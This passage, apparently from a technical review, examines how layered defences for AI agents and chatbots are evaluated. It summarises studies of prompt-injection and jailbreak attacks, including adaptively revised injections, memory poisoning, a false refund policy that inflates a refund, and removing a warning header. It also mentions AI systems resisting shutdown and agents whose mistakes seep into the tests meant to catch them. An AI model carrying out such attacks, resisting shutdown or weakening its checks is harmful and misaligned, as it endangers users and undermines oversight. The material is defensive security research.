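| Significant advantages of rules plus a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 catches after the other three judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

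Yang describes all five as reversals, but some are differences only in degree. The first is the most striking because GPT-5.5 goes from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one. In each case, counting "review" as a catch favours the judge that passes more decisions to someone else.

Whether to count a "review" verdict as stopping an attack depends on what happens after it. The verdict does stop attacks if a person reviews each action and usually decides correctly, but not if nobody responds and the action goes ahead. Yang had no human reviewers in the experiment, so he reports the results counted both ways. A developer with reviewers could include their decisions in the ablation and count the harmful actions they approve.

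### An unrequested model version

Yang sent the actions to each Claude judge in 112 batches. For 50 of the Opus batches, the service used Opus 4.8 although Yang had requested Opus 5. In 36 of these, only the model name in the response showed the change. Yang had planned to analyse only the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so the main results include both versions.

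Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the held-out set but only 32% of those in the tuning set, so comparing Opus's results on the two sets would partly compare two versions of the model. The correlation with the rules was close to zero for both versions, so that result doesn't depend on how the versions were mixed.

Yang later repeated the experiment with fixed versions of all three Claude judges. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions under the primary definition, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95. But the strict scores changed little, ranging from 1.20 to 1.37 layers for pairs of judges and from 1.88 to 2.18 for pairs with rules. In these runs, overlap varied less than the accuracy of individual judges.

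### Alignment techniques with shared failure conditions

The same question arises for methods that train or design a model to behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that relying on several such techniques makes sense only if they don't all fail under the same conditions. Ten independent techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail with probability $10^{-10}$. If their failures coincide completely, the probability is still 0.1, so the other nine add nothing.

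Dung and Mai check seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques include training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and debates in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One of the conditions is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as lower performance. Another is a very large or sudden increase in AI capabilities, which could make a technique that had seemed reliable stop working.

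Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions but also differ in notable ways. Their analysis is theoretical and includes no measured failure rates, so it can't provide a φ or a joint miss rate. Two techniques that share a failure condition may still fail in different cases, as the cosine mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment illustrates. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and other controls around a model, but they consider them promising additions because these controls work so differently from the techniques they analyze.

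If the conclusion is right, researchers should sometimes choose a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as existing methods. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

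## Attackers who adapt to the safeguards

Most ablations, like Yang's, use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can learn from a blocked attempt and try something else. An adaptive attacker knows the safeguards and revises the attack in response. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes "defense-adaptive" attackers, who design the attack around a particular safeguard, from "iterative-adaptive" attackers, who change it between attempts. A tester who reports an adaptive attack should therefore state what the attacker knew and how many attempts they had.

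Suppose an attacker rewords attacks 1 to 70 on the email agent so that the filter F no longer recognises them, while the judge J and the allow-list L stop the same attacks as before. With all the safeguards on, 15 attacks now succeed instead of 5. The leave-one-out effects also change:

| Safeguard | Extra attacks that succeed without it, original wording | Extra attacks that succeed without it, new wording |
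|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 60 |
| L | 15 | 15 |

F was needed to stop ten attacks only because nobody had revised them to get past it. J is now the only safeguard that stops attacks 11 to 70, although it looked redundant in the original test. If the developer had removed J after that test, 75 of the 100 attacks would now succeed.

A safeguard can also look useless because the test set lacks the attacks it is meant to stop. If the set contained only attacks that do harm inside the mailbox, L would stop none of them.

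### Fixed and revised attacks in AutoDojo

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well safeguards protect agents when the attacks can change. They compared AgentDojo's standard injection with injections that a language model revised over six rounds. After each round, the model received only the number of attempts that had succeeded. The main experiment tested ten safeguards on five models, using 389 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table shows the results for seven of the safeguards on GPT-4o-mini.

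| Safeguard | Success of fixed attack | Success of revised attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. The other four restrict the agent's actions. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes from the user's request, and DRIFT checks calls against a plan. ROPE and CaMeL check where the values in a call came from.

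PIGuard and CaMeL appear equally secure against the fixed attack, but when the attacks change, PIGuard lets more than a quarter of them through while CaMeL still lets none through. However, an agent protected by CaMeL completes far fewer ordinary tasks. Without any safeguard, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so that test could show almost no benefit from adding one.

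The revised attacks did worse than the fixed one against the unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent. This is partly because Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be new, so the search couldn't return an original that worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the safer estimate.

Ma and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, and Progent's two figures differ by only two attacks. They also revised the attacks on Progent and DRIFT while those safeguards ran on a cheaper model than in the final test, so these two may have faced weaker attacks than the others. Several of the researchers also designed ROPE. The large increases for the three text filters are much stronger evidence than the ranking of the four action-based safeguards.

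An adaptive test measures one attacker's ability, and more information doesn't always help that attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave the revising model PIGuard's scores and the reasons its attempts had failed, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The new injections were better at passing the filter but worse at steering the agent. Ma and colleagues also describe much more successful attacks in work by Nasr and colleagues, where attackers with full knowledge of the safeguards and ample resources, including human experts, broke most of the prompt-based and filter-based safeguards in over 90% of cases.

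Attack success also varied with how much the user's request left open. Against PIGuard, revised attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified both the action and its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user left the action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The second figure comes from only 24 cases built on four tasks. Still, an ablation that uses only precise requests could make a filter look more effective than it will be in ordinary use.

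### Seven safeguards against three attacks

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports attacks on seven safeguards, separately and together. The tests used chat models, not agents. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model answer a harmful request it should refuse. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer was harmful. The results therefore may not apply to prompt injection or to agents that use tools.

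Alotaibi and Ahmed mainly tested Vicuna-7B, an open model that is fairly easy to attack. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily. Both models date from 2023. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against Vicuna on 100 harmful requests, with one safeguard on at a time. One attack was fixed, and the other two, here called A and B, adapted by revising their prompts in different ways.

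| Safeguard | How it works | Fixed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 32% | 75% | 21% |
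| Refusal prompt | Adds text to the system prompt that encourages refusal | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model to classify prompts and answers | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Attack A tried a median of 720 prompts per request and attack B only 24, so the figures are easier to compare within a column than across columns. The likelihood filter stops every fixed attack but has almost no effect on A or B. The guard model provides nearly all the protection against A, reducing the success rate from 74% to 3%. Against B, it reduces the rate only from 22% to 19%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that extra attempts can't explain the guard's worse result against B, since B made about a thirtieth as many as A.

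The refusal prompt, by contrast, has no effect on attack A but cuts the success of attack B by two-thirds. A developer who tested only with A might keep the guard and discard the refusal prompt, while one who tested only with B might do the reverse. The comparison with the unprotected model may understate the safeguards' effect, because searches against a safeguard continued from prompts from the unprotected run.

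An experimenter must also decide whether the attacker can revise the attacks after each change to the stack. Replaying the same attacks isolates the effect of the change, but a real attacker would revise them. Running a new search for each configuration is more realistic, but the searches may find prompts of different quality. With separate searches on Llama-2, the perturbation aggregator seemed to raise the success rate of attack A from 15% to 50%. When the same prompts, found by attacking the unprotected model, were used for both configurations, the rate was 15% without the aggregator and 17% with it. The search against the aggregator had found stronger prompts, which succeeded 42% of the time even on the unprotected model. Reporting both comparisons shows how much of the measured difference comes from the search.

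### Three kinds of overlap

To find out whether two safeguards overlap, an experimenter might attack each one separately and compare which requests get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that this doesn't measure the overlap in the joint-miss formula, and they separate three quantities:

- *Overlap in requests*: whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker prepares separate prompts for each one.
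- *Overlap in inputs*: whether the safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the joint-miss formula describes.
- *Stack leakage*: how often attacks succeed when the attacker targets the assembled stack.

Suppose an attacker wants the answer to one forbidden question. One wording gets past a filter but not a judge, and another gets past the judge but not the filter. The two safeguards' failures overlap completely if we count requests, since the same question gets past each one, but not at all if we count wordings, since neither wording gets past both. Neither measure of overlap determines the stack leakage, because an attacker who works against both safeguards at once may or may not find a third wording that passes both. One safeguard may also change the text that the next one receives.

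Two attacks on the same 100 requests tend to succeed on the same ones even without safeguards, because some requests are easier to get answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this overlap by running attack A three times against the unprotected Vicuna model. The correlation φ between the outcomes of two runs averaged 0.620.

They then compared the safeguards in pairs. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The baseline was the agreement between two attacks on an unprotected model, and the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Five pairs were above the baseline, but by at most 0.026, so none clearly exceeded it. With φ this high, the safeguards weren't independent, but the experiment can't show that any two share a weakness.

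To estimate how much of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted the model

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}) = \alpha_d + u_i$$

Here $\alpha_d$ depends on the safeguard $d$, and $u_i$ is how easily request $i$ gets a harmful answer, whichever safeguard is on. If the safeguards had only request difficulty in common, the average φ for the 15 pairs would be 0.487 under this statistical model. The observed average was 0.585, so difficulty accounts for 83% of it. A second method, which adjusts for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, gives 71%. That method gives only 34% on Llama-2, so neither percentage holds for every model.

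The guard model almost never failed under attack A, so pairs that included it had correlations near zero. Its failures were too few to show much about whether it and the other safeguards tend to fail together. This kind of analysis is therefore least informative about the strongest safeguards.

**Overlap in inputs.** Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, collected from all the searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both gave the same results as the unprotected model. Without running the same prompts on the unprotected model, this φ could be mistaken for a perfect shared weakness.

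That comparison also helps when a safeguard blocks many prompts. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

The final test measured stack leakage by running attack A against the assembled stack. The predicted leakage in this table is the share of requests that got past every safeguard when the attacker targeted each one separately.

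| Stack | Predicted leakage | Measured leakage | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six without the guard, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Six without the guard, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The differences for the seven-safeguard stack are too small to interpret. Without the guard, leakage was clearly higher than predicted on both models. Multiplying the six success rates for Vicuna would have given an even lower prediction of about 14%.

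Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between searches can also produce a gap. Each run against the unprotected Vicuna model succeeds on 74% of requests, but by the joint-miss formula, two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The same prediction method would therefore understate leakage by about seven points for two safeguards that do nothing. That matches the gap for the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic together, where predicted leakage was 65% and actual leakage was 72%. The predictions from separate tests were too low, but the experiment does not show that interactions were the reason.

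The evidence that safeguards interact is stronger for false refusals. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, so the full stack was predicted to refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Differences between searches can't explain this, because nobody revised the harmless prompts, and the rate was the same in all three runs. The unprotected model refused 8%.

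All the attack results depend on grading by a language model. When it graded the same answer twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases. A second grader agreed with it on 78% to 87% of the answers in a sample. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the automatic verdicts, and counted 494 successful attacks where the graders counted 402. Errors of this size can't explain a fall from 74% to 3%, but they could explain small differences between the other safeguards. With the researcher's labels, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the baseline correlation.

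### Safeguards enforced outside the model

In AutoDojo, the safeguards that restrict actions held up better than the text filters. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers have too much confidence in such safeguards, because most of the evidence for them comes from fixed attacks. They tested Progent by attacking the language model that updates its rules, the only part of Progent an attacker might persuade.

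The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. Over three repetitions, the average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%. During standard attacks, Progent also lowered the share of user tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack was less effective at persuading the agent. They didn't run it with Progent off, so they can't tell whether Progent stopped it or it would have failed anyway. In one of the three suites, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so only the other two can show an effect. The paper isn't peer-reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle. They present the result as a small piece of evidence that Progent can withstand adaptation,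 which is about all the experiment supports.

No wording of an attack can change a fixed rule such as a recipient allow-list, and this argument doesn't depend on testing. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) applies it to a system that fixes its policy before it reads any untrusted text. If the policy is sound, even an attacker who knows it can only steer the agent among the actions the policy permits. Adaptive attacks never succeeded in the paper's main tests, but they succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios when a language model chose the policy.

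*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for systems that label data as trusted or untrusted. Let $T(t,u)$ be any value that the system labels as trusted, where $t$ is the trusted input and $u$ the untrusted input. Then, for any two untrusted inputs $u$ and $u'$,

$$T(t,u)=T(t,u')$$

The trusted value stays the same whatever an attacker writes in $u$. In the paper's email example, an injection can't alter the subject and body because they are trusted, but the theorem doesn't protect the recipient, which is untrusted.

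An ablation can still measure how often such a guarantee matters and how much it reduces benign utility. But a developer can rely on the guarantee even against untested attacks, as long as its assumptions hold and it covers the harm in question.

### Where the guarantee ends

A policy that permits an action may not detect when the agent uses it incorrectly. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which the attacker interferes with the user's own task instead of adding another one. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cites a false refund policy. The agent should refund $899.99 but refunds $1,074.99, using the same tool it would have used for the correct refund.

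Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a safeguard and 15.4% with a policy on tool use. An ablation on this set would make the policy look almost useless, although similar policies stop most attacks in AgentDojo. A safeguard that detects and removes injections reduced success to 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's goal directly, but only to 12.1% for those that made a false claim about the current situation. An attacker who can't make the agent use a forbidden tool has good reason to try this kind of attack instead.

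*Sapien* (2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, then checks whether a policy still allows any sequence of tool calls that reaches the attacker's goal. The result therefore doesn't depend on the attacker's ability to persuade the model. Sapien's detailed policies blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 AgentDojo cases, depending on the model that wrote them. In 212 cases where the attacker's goal required the same tools as the user's task, they blocked 64.6%, while a simple list of permitted tools blocked 32.4%. These figures aren't comparable to an ordinary attack success rate, since a real attacker would first have to take control of the agent.

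The guarantee also depends on the software around the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the policy, the code that enforces it, the tools, the tracking of untrusted data or the approval channel. Even without tampering, CaMeL's software can leave a value marked as trusted after an untrusted condition has influenced it, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Untrusted data can also affect which branch of a permitted plan the agent follows. Narisetty and colleagues add that a user may paste an attacker's text into a request, where the system treats it as trusted.

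A simplified version of a safeguard may lose the original's guarantee. *INFUSE* adapted CaMeL and Progent to control an agent's shell commands and found no measurable improvement in security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations.

Some harms involve no forbidden action. For example, an injected document can make the agent write a misleading summary, and a rule on tool calls will not prevent the user from believing it.

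Attacks are hardest to prevent when the user wants outside text to decide what the agent does. If the user asks the agent to carry out an online to-do list, Sapien writes new rules from the list once the agent has read it. Someone who can edit the list can add a harmful task without a prompt injection, and the new rules will permit it. The usual remedy is to ask the user to approve each important action, but the user may approve it without checking.

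## When the model, the surrounding software or the code changes

An ablation result can go out of date even if attackers learn nothing new. Developers replace the model, update the software that connects it to its tools, and adjust rules and settings. Any of these changes can alter what a safeguard does, so a result may hold only for the configuration tested.

### The same safeguards around two models

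In *NRT-Bench*, the clearest example so far, one set of safeguards seemed to help one model and harm another. The benchmark simulates a nuclear power plant's control room. Five agents with different jobs, all running on the same model, operate the plant while an attacker sends them messages for up to ten turns. The attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as the removal of heat from the core. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so no language model judges the result.

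The experimenter has ten switches for safeguards. Nine control individual safeguards, including a two-person check on high-impact actions and a limit on messages per sender, and the tenth turns on the full set. One of the five agents is a safety advisor, which can be absent, give advice only, have a veto that the senior operator can override, or have a final veto. The published experiments only compare runs with no safeguards to runs with all of them, and runs with no advisor to runs with an advice-only advisor, so they can't show which of the safeguards caused an effect.

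The table shows the attack success rate without and with the full set of safeguards, in each of the four settings tested.

| Plant at the start | Advisor | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Advice only | 18.1% to 1.4% (−16.7) | 33.3% to 43.1% (+9.8) |
| Normal operation | Absent | 26.4% to 20.8% (−5.6) | 38.2% to 33.3% (−4.9) |
| Coolant leak | Advice only | 40.3% to 29.2% (−11.1) | 33.3% to 33.3% (0) |
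| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% to 29.2% (+5.6) | 40.8% to 44.4% (+3.6) |

The paper's table shows that, with each model, the safeguards raised attack success in at least one setting and lowered it in at least one other. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration. Over all four settings, the safeguards lowered attack success by 6.9 points with GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

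Each rate comes from about 72 sessions. If we treat the sessions as independent, the 95% interval for the 9.8-point rise runs from about −6 to +26 points, so the safeguards may not have harmed Claude Haiku 4.5. There is stronger evidence that they worked less well with Claude Haiku 4.5 in this setting, since the two effects differ by about 26 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 45. But this is the largest difference among the four settings, and some of it may come from the attacks, because the attacker wrote new messages for each model.

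The paper's explanation is that the safeguards recognised fewer of Claude Haiku 4.5's actions. That could account for safeguards having no effect, but not for more attacks succeeding. The paper also doesn't report how often each model wrote its actions in ordinary prose, which the safeguards don't recognise.

The advisor may better explain the first row. With the safeguards on and the plant in normal operation, adding the advisor cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. This fits the logs, in which the Claude advisor approved many requests that the GPT advisor rejected. During the coolant leak, however, adding the Claude advisor lowered attack success from 44.4% to 33.3%. To test either explanation, an experimenter could replay the same messages with the safeguards on and off, and record the form of each action and the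 advisor's decision.

The experimenters replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models. The order of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed, with attacks succeeding in 11.4% and 8.7% of sessions respectively. At least 9 of the 13 sessions in which attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 had failed against GPT-5.4-mini. A developer who switched models could therefore see almost the same attack success rate even though a different set of attacks succeeded.

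The four models' failures in *NRT-Bench* overlapped about as much as they would by chance. *NRT-Bench* describes them as nearly disjoint because 50 sessions defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. If the failures were independent, however, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model, and almost certainly none would defeat all four. The replay also ran each session only once per model, so some of the differences may come from random variation within a model.

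### A safeguard missing from the list

Changing the software around a model can remove a safeguard that nobody had listed. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) tested three agent programs, Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with five language models. In each of three attacks, another agent sent a task containing a hidden harmful step. Han ran each attack 20 times on every combination of program and model.

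Running deepseek-v4-pro, Hermes refused one of these attacks all 20 times. With the same model, the attack succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs in the other two programs. Han recorded everything each program sent to the model. Hermes placed a header above the attacker's message, warning that the message came from an untrusted outside agent and that the model should not follow instructions in it. OpenClaw's header only identified where the message came from, and Claude Code added no header.

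Han then replaced the warning in Hermes with a sentence that called the message "routine". The attack succeeded in 60% of 20 runs, up from zero, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The warning therefore helped prevent this attack, but the 60-point rise may overstate the effect of deleting it, because the new wording also suggested that the message was safe. Han had also chosen the combination with the greatest contrast between programs, so the warning probably matters less in most others.

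Two similar experiments on Hermes tested other ways for harmful content to reach the model. When the attacker's tool was already installed, the attack succeeded in 95% of runs. Adding a warning above the tool's description reduced this to zero. When Han gave Hermes a memory of an earlier successful attack, the success rate rose from zero to 35%. Adding a warning label to the memory brought it back to zero.

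*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that included the missing comparison with no label. With a strong warning, the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse was 56 to 61 percentage points lower than with no label. A weak warning lowered it by about a quarter to a half as much. Han also repeated the comparison within a single day, alternating between conditions. The model still failed to refuse most often when messages had no label, so a change in the model service over time is unlikely to explain the result.

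The warning's effect still depended on what else the model read. Disguising the message's origin made the warning less effective overall, but more effective in some agent programs. The content of the agent's memory had a larger effect than any label. Memories of successful manipulation made the model less likely to refuse, while memories of failed attempts made it more likely to. The results of an ablation that starts with an empty memory may therefore not apply to an agent that has been running for months.

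A developer who lists an agent's safeguards would probably include its filters and permission rules, but might overlook one sentence in a message header or a filter run by the company that hosts the model, like the one that stopped 54 attacks in the ChannelGuard tests. If the developer moves the agent to different software or a different host, these protections can disappear even though every listed safeguard is still on. Comparing the complete text sent to the model before and after the move would reveal a missing header, but to detect a host's filter, the developer has to check the responses the host returns.

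The software also affects where an attack stops. In another of Han's tests, with the model kimi-k2.7-code, an attack succeeded in every run on Claude Code and in none on OpenClaw. The model also complied with the attack in all 20 OpenClaw runs, but the program's own controls blocked it. Those controls were necessary with this model, but a model that refused the request would never have triggered them.

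### Mutation testing

Software teams usually run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code, a practice called continuous integration. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose adding a check for routed stages, based on mutation testing.

In mutation testing, a programmer deliberately introduces faults into a program and runs its tests on each faulty version, or mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test still passes, either the tests are too weak or the fault doesn't change what the program does.

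For a routed stage, the mutants are versions of the stage with altered verdicts, and the benchmark of attacks and harmless inputs serves as the test. One mutant always returns "malicious", another always returns "benign", and others return random verdicts. A mutant counts as killed if the exact McNemar test finds a significant difference between the mutant's decisions and the real stage's decisions on the benchmark.

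A mutant can survive for three reasons. The stack may be built so that the stage's verdicts change few outcomes, and better verdicts would hardly matter. The stage's verdicts may be no better than random ones. Or the benchmark may be too small or too easy to show the difference. The developer can rule out the first two by counting the harmless inputs that a "benign" verdict can release, and by measuring how well the stage separates attacks from harmless inputs.

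### The substitution check, step by step

The check needs only two runs of the benchmark:

1. Run the stack normally, then run it again with the stage's verdict fixed at "benign".
2. List the forwarded inputs that the second run released. These are the admissible set. Count the attacks and the harmless inputs in it.
3. Work out the result for "always malicious" by marking every forwarded input as blocked. This needs no third run.
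4. Compare the normal run with both constants, using a significance threshold of 0.025 for each to allow for two tests. Raise a flag unless the real stage makes significantly more correct decisions than each constant.
5. If the admissible set has at least 25 harmless inputs, generate many sets of random verdicts with the same share of "malicious" verdicts as the real stage. Raise a flag unless the real stage is significantly better than at least 95% of them. Raise another if more than 5% of them are significantly better than the real stage.
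6. Reject the code change if there is any flag, unless the developers have declared the stage redundant.

In the earlier example of a routed stage, the email agent's judge could release only 10 messages, all of them attacks. If it recognises eight, the other two get through. Always answering "malicious" would stop both, so the check flags the judge. The check would flag even a perfect judge, which could only match the constant answer because the count of harmless inputs in step 2 is zero.

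Step 3 works only if a verdict doesn't affect how the stack handles later inputs. If a rule in the stack makes later handling depend on earlier verdicts, the developer also has to run the second constant. The check was also designed for a gateway that gives the same decision every time. If an agent's behaviour varies, the developer would need to run each version several times.

### Seeded faults

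Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested the check on a simulated stack of public classifiers. They varied which inputs reached the routed stage, which inputs that stage could release and which classifier it used, and they introduced four faults. They used one part of the data to choose the minimum of 25 harmless inputs, then tested the check on the remaining 42 configurations.

They compared it with two simpler methods, both of which need a known good version. A regression check flags a version whose final decisions are significantly worse than before. A model-quality monitor flags a fall in the classifier's AUC on the inputs that reach it. The table shows in how many of the 42 configurations each method detected the fault.

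| Fault | Substitution check | Regression check | Model-quality monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's ranking reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Most of the classifier's signal replaced by noise | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| "Benign" verdicts no longer release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's threshold moved | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The monitor was best at detecting a broken classifier. Only the substitution check detected the closed release rule every time. The monitor missed it because the classifier itself still worked, and the regression check often missed it when nearly all the forwarded inputs were attacks. The regression check was best at detecting the moved threshold, which often made the classifier worse without making it useless. A team would need all three methods to cover these faults.

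The check also flagged the healthy classifier in 25 of the 42 configurations. These flags were accurate, because the classifier didn't beat the better constant in any of the 25. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report no false alarms because they count a flag as false only when the healthy classifier beats both constants. Even so, the check would reject a developer's code from the first day.

If the developer then declares the stage redundant, step 6 ignores later flags too. To detect a new fault in such a stage, the developer has to compare the flags and the counts from step 2 with those from the previous version.

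### Six versions of one gateway

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also ran the check on six saved versions of their gateway, BARBICAN. The first two made identical decisions and share a row in the table. Another part of the gateway compares inputs with a memory of example attacks, which still contained entries from the benchmark in the first three versions.

| Version | Attacks detected | False alarms | Harmless inputs the stage can release | AUC on forwarded inputs | Constant it failed to beat |
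|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 90.76% | 43.20% | 3,309 | 0.80 | "Benign" |
| Tokenizer fault introduced | 97.77% | 64.52% | 3,309 | 0.55 | "Benign" |
| Memory cleaned | 80.72% | 4.16% | 0 | 0.47 | "Malicious" |
| Version in the main experiment | 80.67% | 4.16% | 0 | 0.37 | "Malicious" |
| Tokenizer corrected | 80.34% | 4.16% | 0 | 0.79 | "Malicious" |

When the tokenizer fault first appeared, it raised the false alarm rate by 21 percentage points. After the developers cleaned the memory, correcting the same fault barely changed the rate. The cleaning had changed data used elsewhere in the gateway, and the arbitration stage lost its influence as a result. It also reduced the false alarm rate from 64.52% to 4.16%, so the overall figures gave no reason to suspect a problem with the arbitrator.

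The check flagged all six versions, so the flag alone would not have shown when the change happened. The drop in releasable harmless inputs from 3,309 to zero would have revealed the timing. The model-quality monitor correctly identified the three versions with the tokenizer fault. All six runs used the classifier from the main experiment because the earlier model files had not been saved with the code. The table therefore shows the effect of changes to the code and stored data, but it isn't an exact history of the gateway.

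One of the flags also depends on treating a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. In the first two versions, the stage stopped 485 attacks that "always benign" would have let through, and wrongly blocked 436 harmless inputs. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11), so the check flagged the stage. A developer who considers a missed attack much worse than a false alarm would have good reason to keep the stage.

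A routed stage can also become useless with no change to the code. In the simulation, the Llama Guard 3 classifier, with its threshold fixed, did worse than the better constant once attacks exceeded about 74% to 88% of the forwarded inputs, depending on the release rule. An old ablation may no longer describe a stage if a campaign of attacks or a stricter earlier filter changes the inputs that reach it.

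### How routine work weakens safeguards

Safeguards that involve people can weaken through many small, reasonable decisions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. One of the paper's methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method from safety engineering, traces how normal variation in several connected activities can combine to cause harm even if no part has failed.

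They identify four patterns:

- *Correlated drift*: staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of agent-written code grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all reduce protection, because the same pressures of productivity and alert fatigue are behind them.
- *Model replacement*: the agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitors still have settings designed for the old model.
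- *Codebase saturation*: the agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation that later checks use as their standard. Its systematic mistakes can then become part of the tests meant to catch them.
- *Anchored review*: the reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code, and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

The first pattern can remove a backup without changing the attack success rate. In the email example, F and J both stop attacks 11 to 70. Suppose the developer exempts a trusted group of senders from F, and 20 of those attacks come from that group. J still stops all 20, so the attack success rate stays at 5%. But removing J would now let those 20 through, whereas before the exemption it would have let through no additional attacks. If someone later exempts the same senders from J, the rate rises to 25%. Repeating the ablation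 after the first exemption would reveal the lost backup while J still stops the attacks.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that published safety frameworks describe access rules, sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who keeps the policies behind them up to date. If nobody is responsible for this, reviewers may approve each change individually without anyone checking the cumulative effect.

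These patterns are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, although the method is meant for observing how people work. They used a language model to suggest possible patterns and discarded some that proved unrealistic. Their analysis also assumes that the agent isn't trying to evade its safeguards. Some of the patterns can still be tested. To measure anchoring, for example, an experimenter could plant faulty changes and give only half of the reviewers the agent's explanation.

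Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how long someone takes to respond to an alert, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. A large change in any of these measures is a reason to test the safeguards again, though the measures don't show which safeguards stop attacks.

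### When to repeat the ablation

Running every configuration after every change would cost too much. The type of change can determine which tests to repeat first.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version in the agent or in a safeguard | The ablation, with the saved attacks and with newly written ones |
| An update to the agent software, or a new host | A comparison of the full text sent to the model and a check for provider filters, then the ablation if either has changed |
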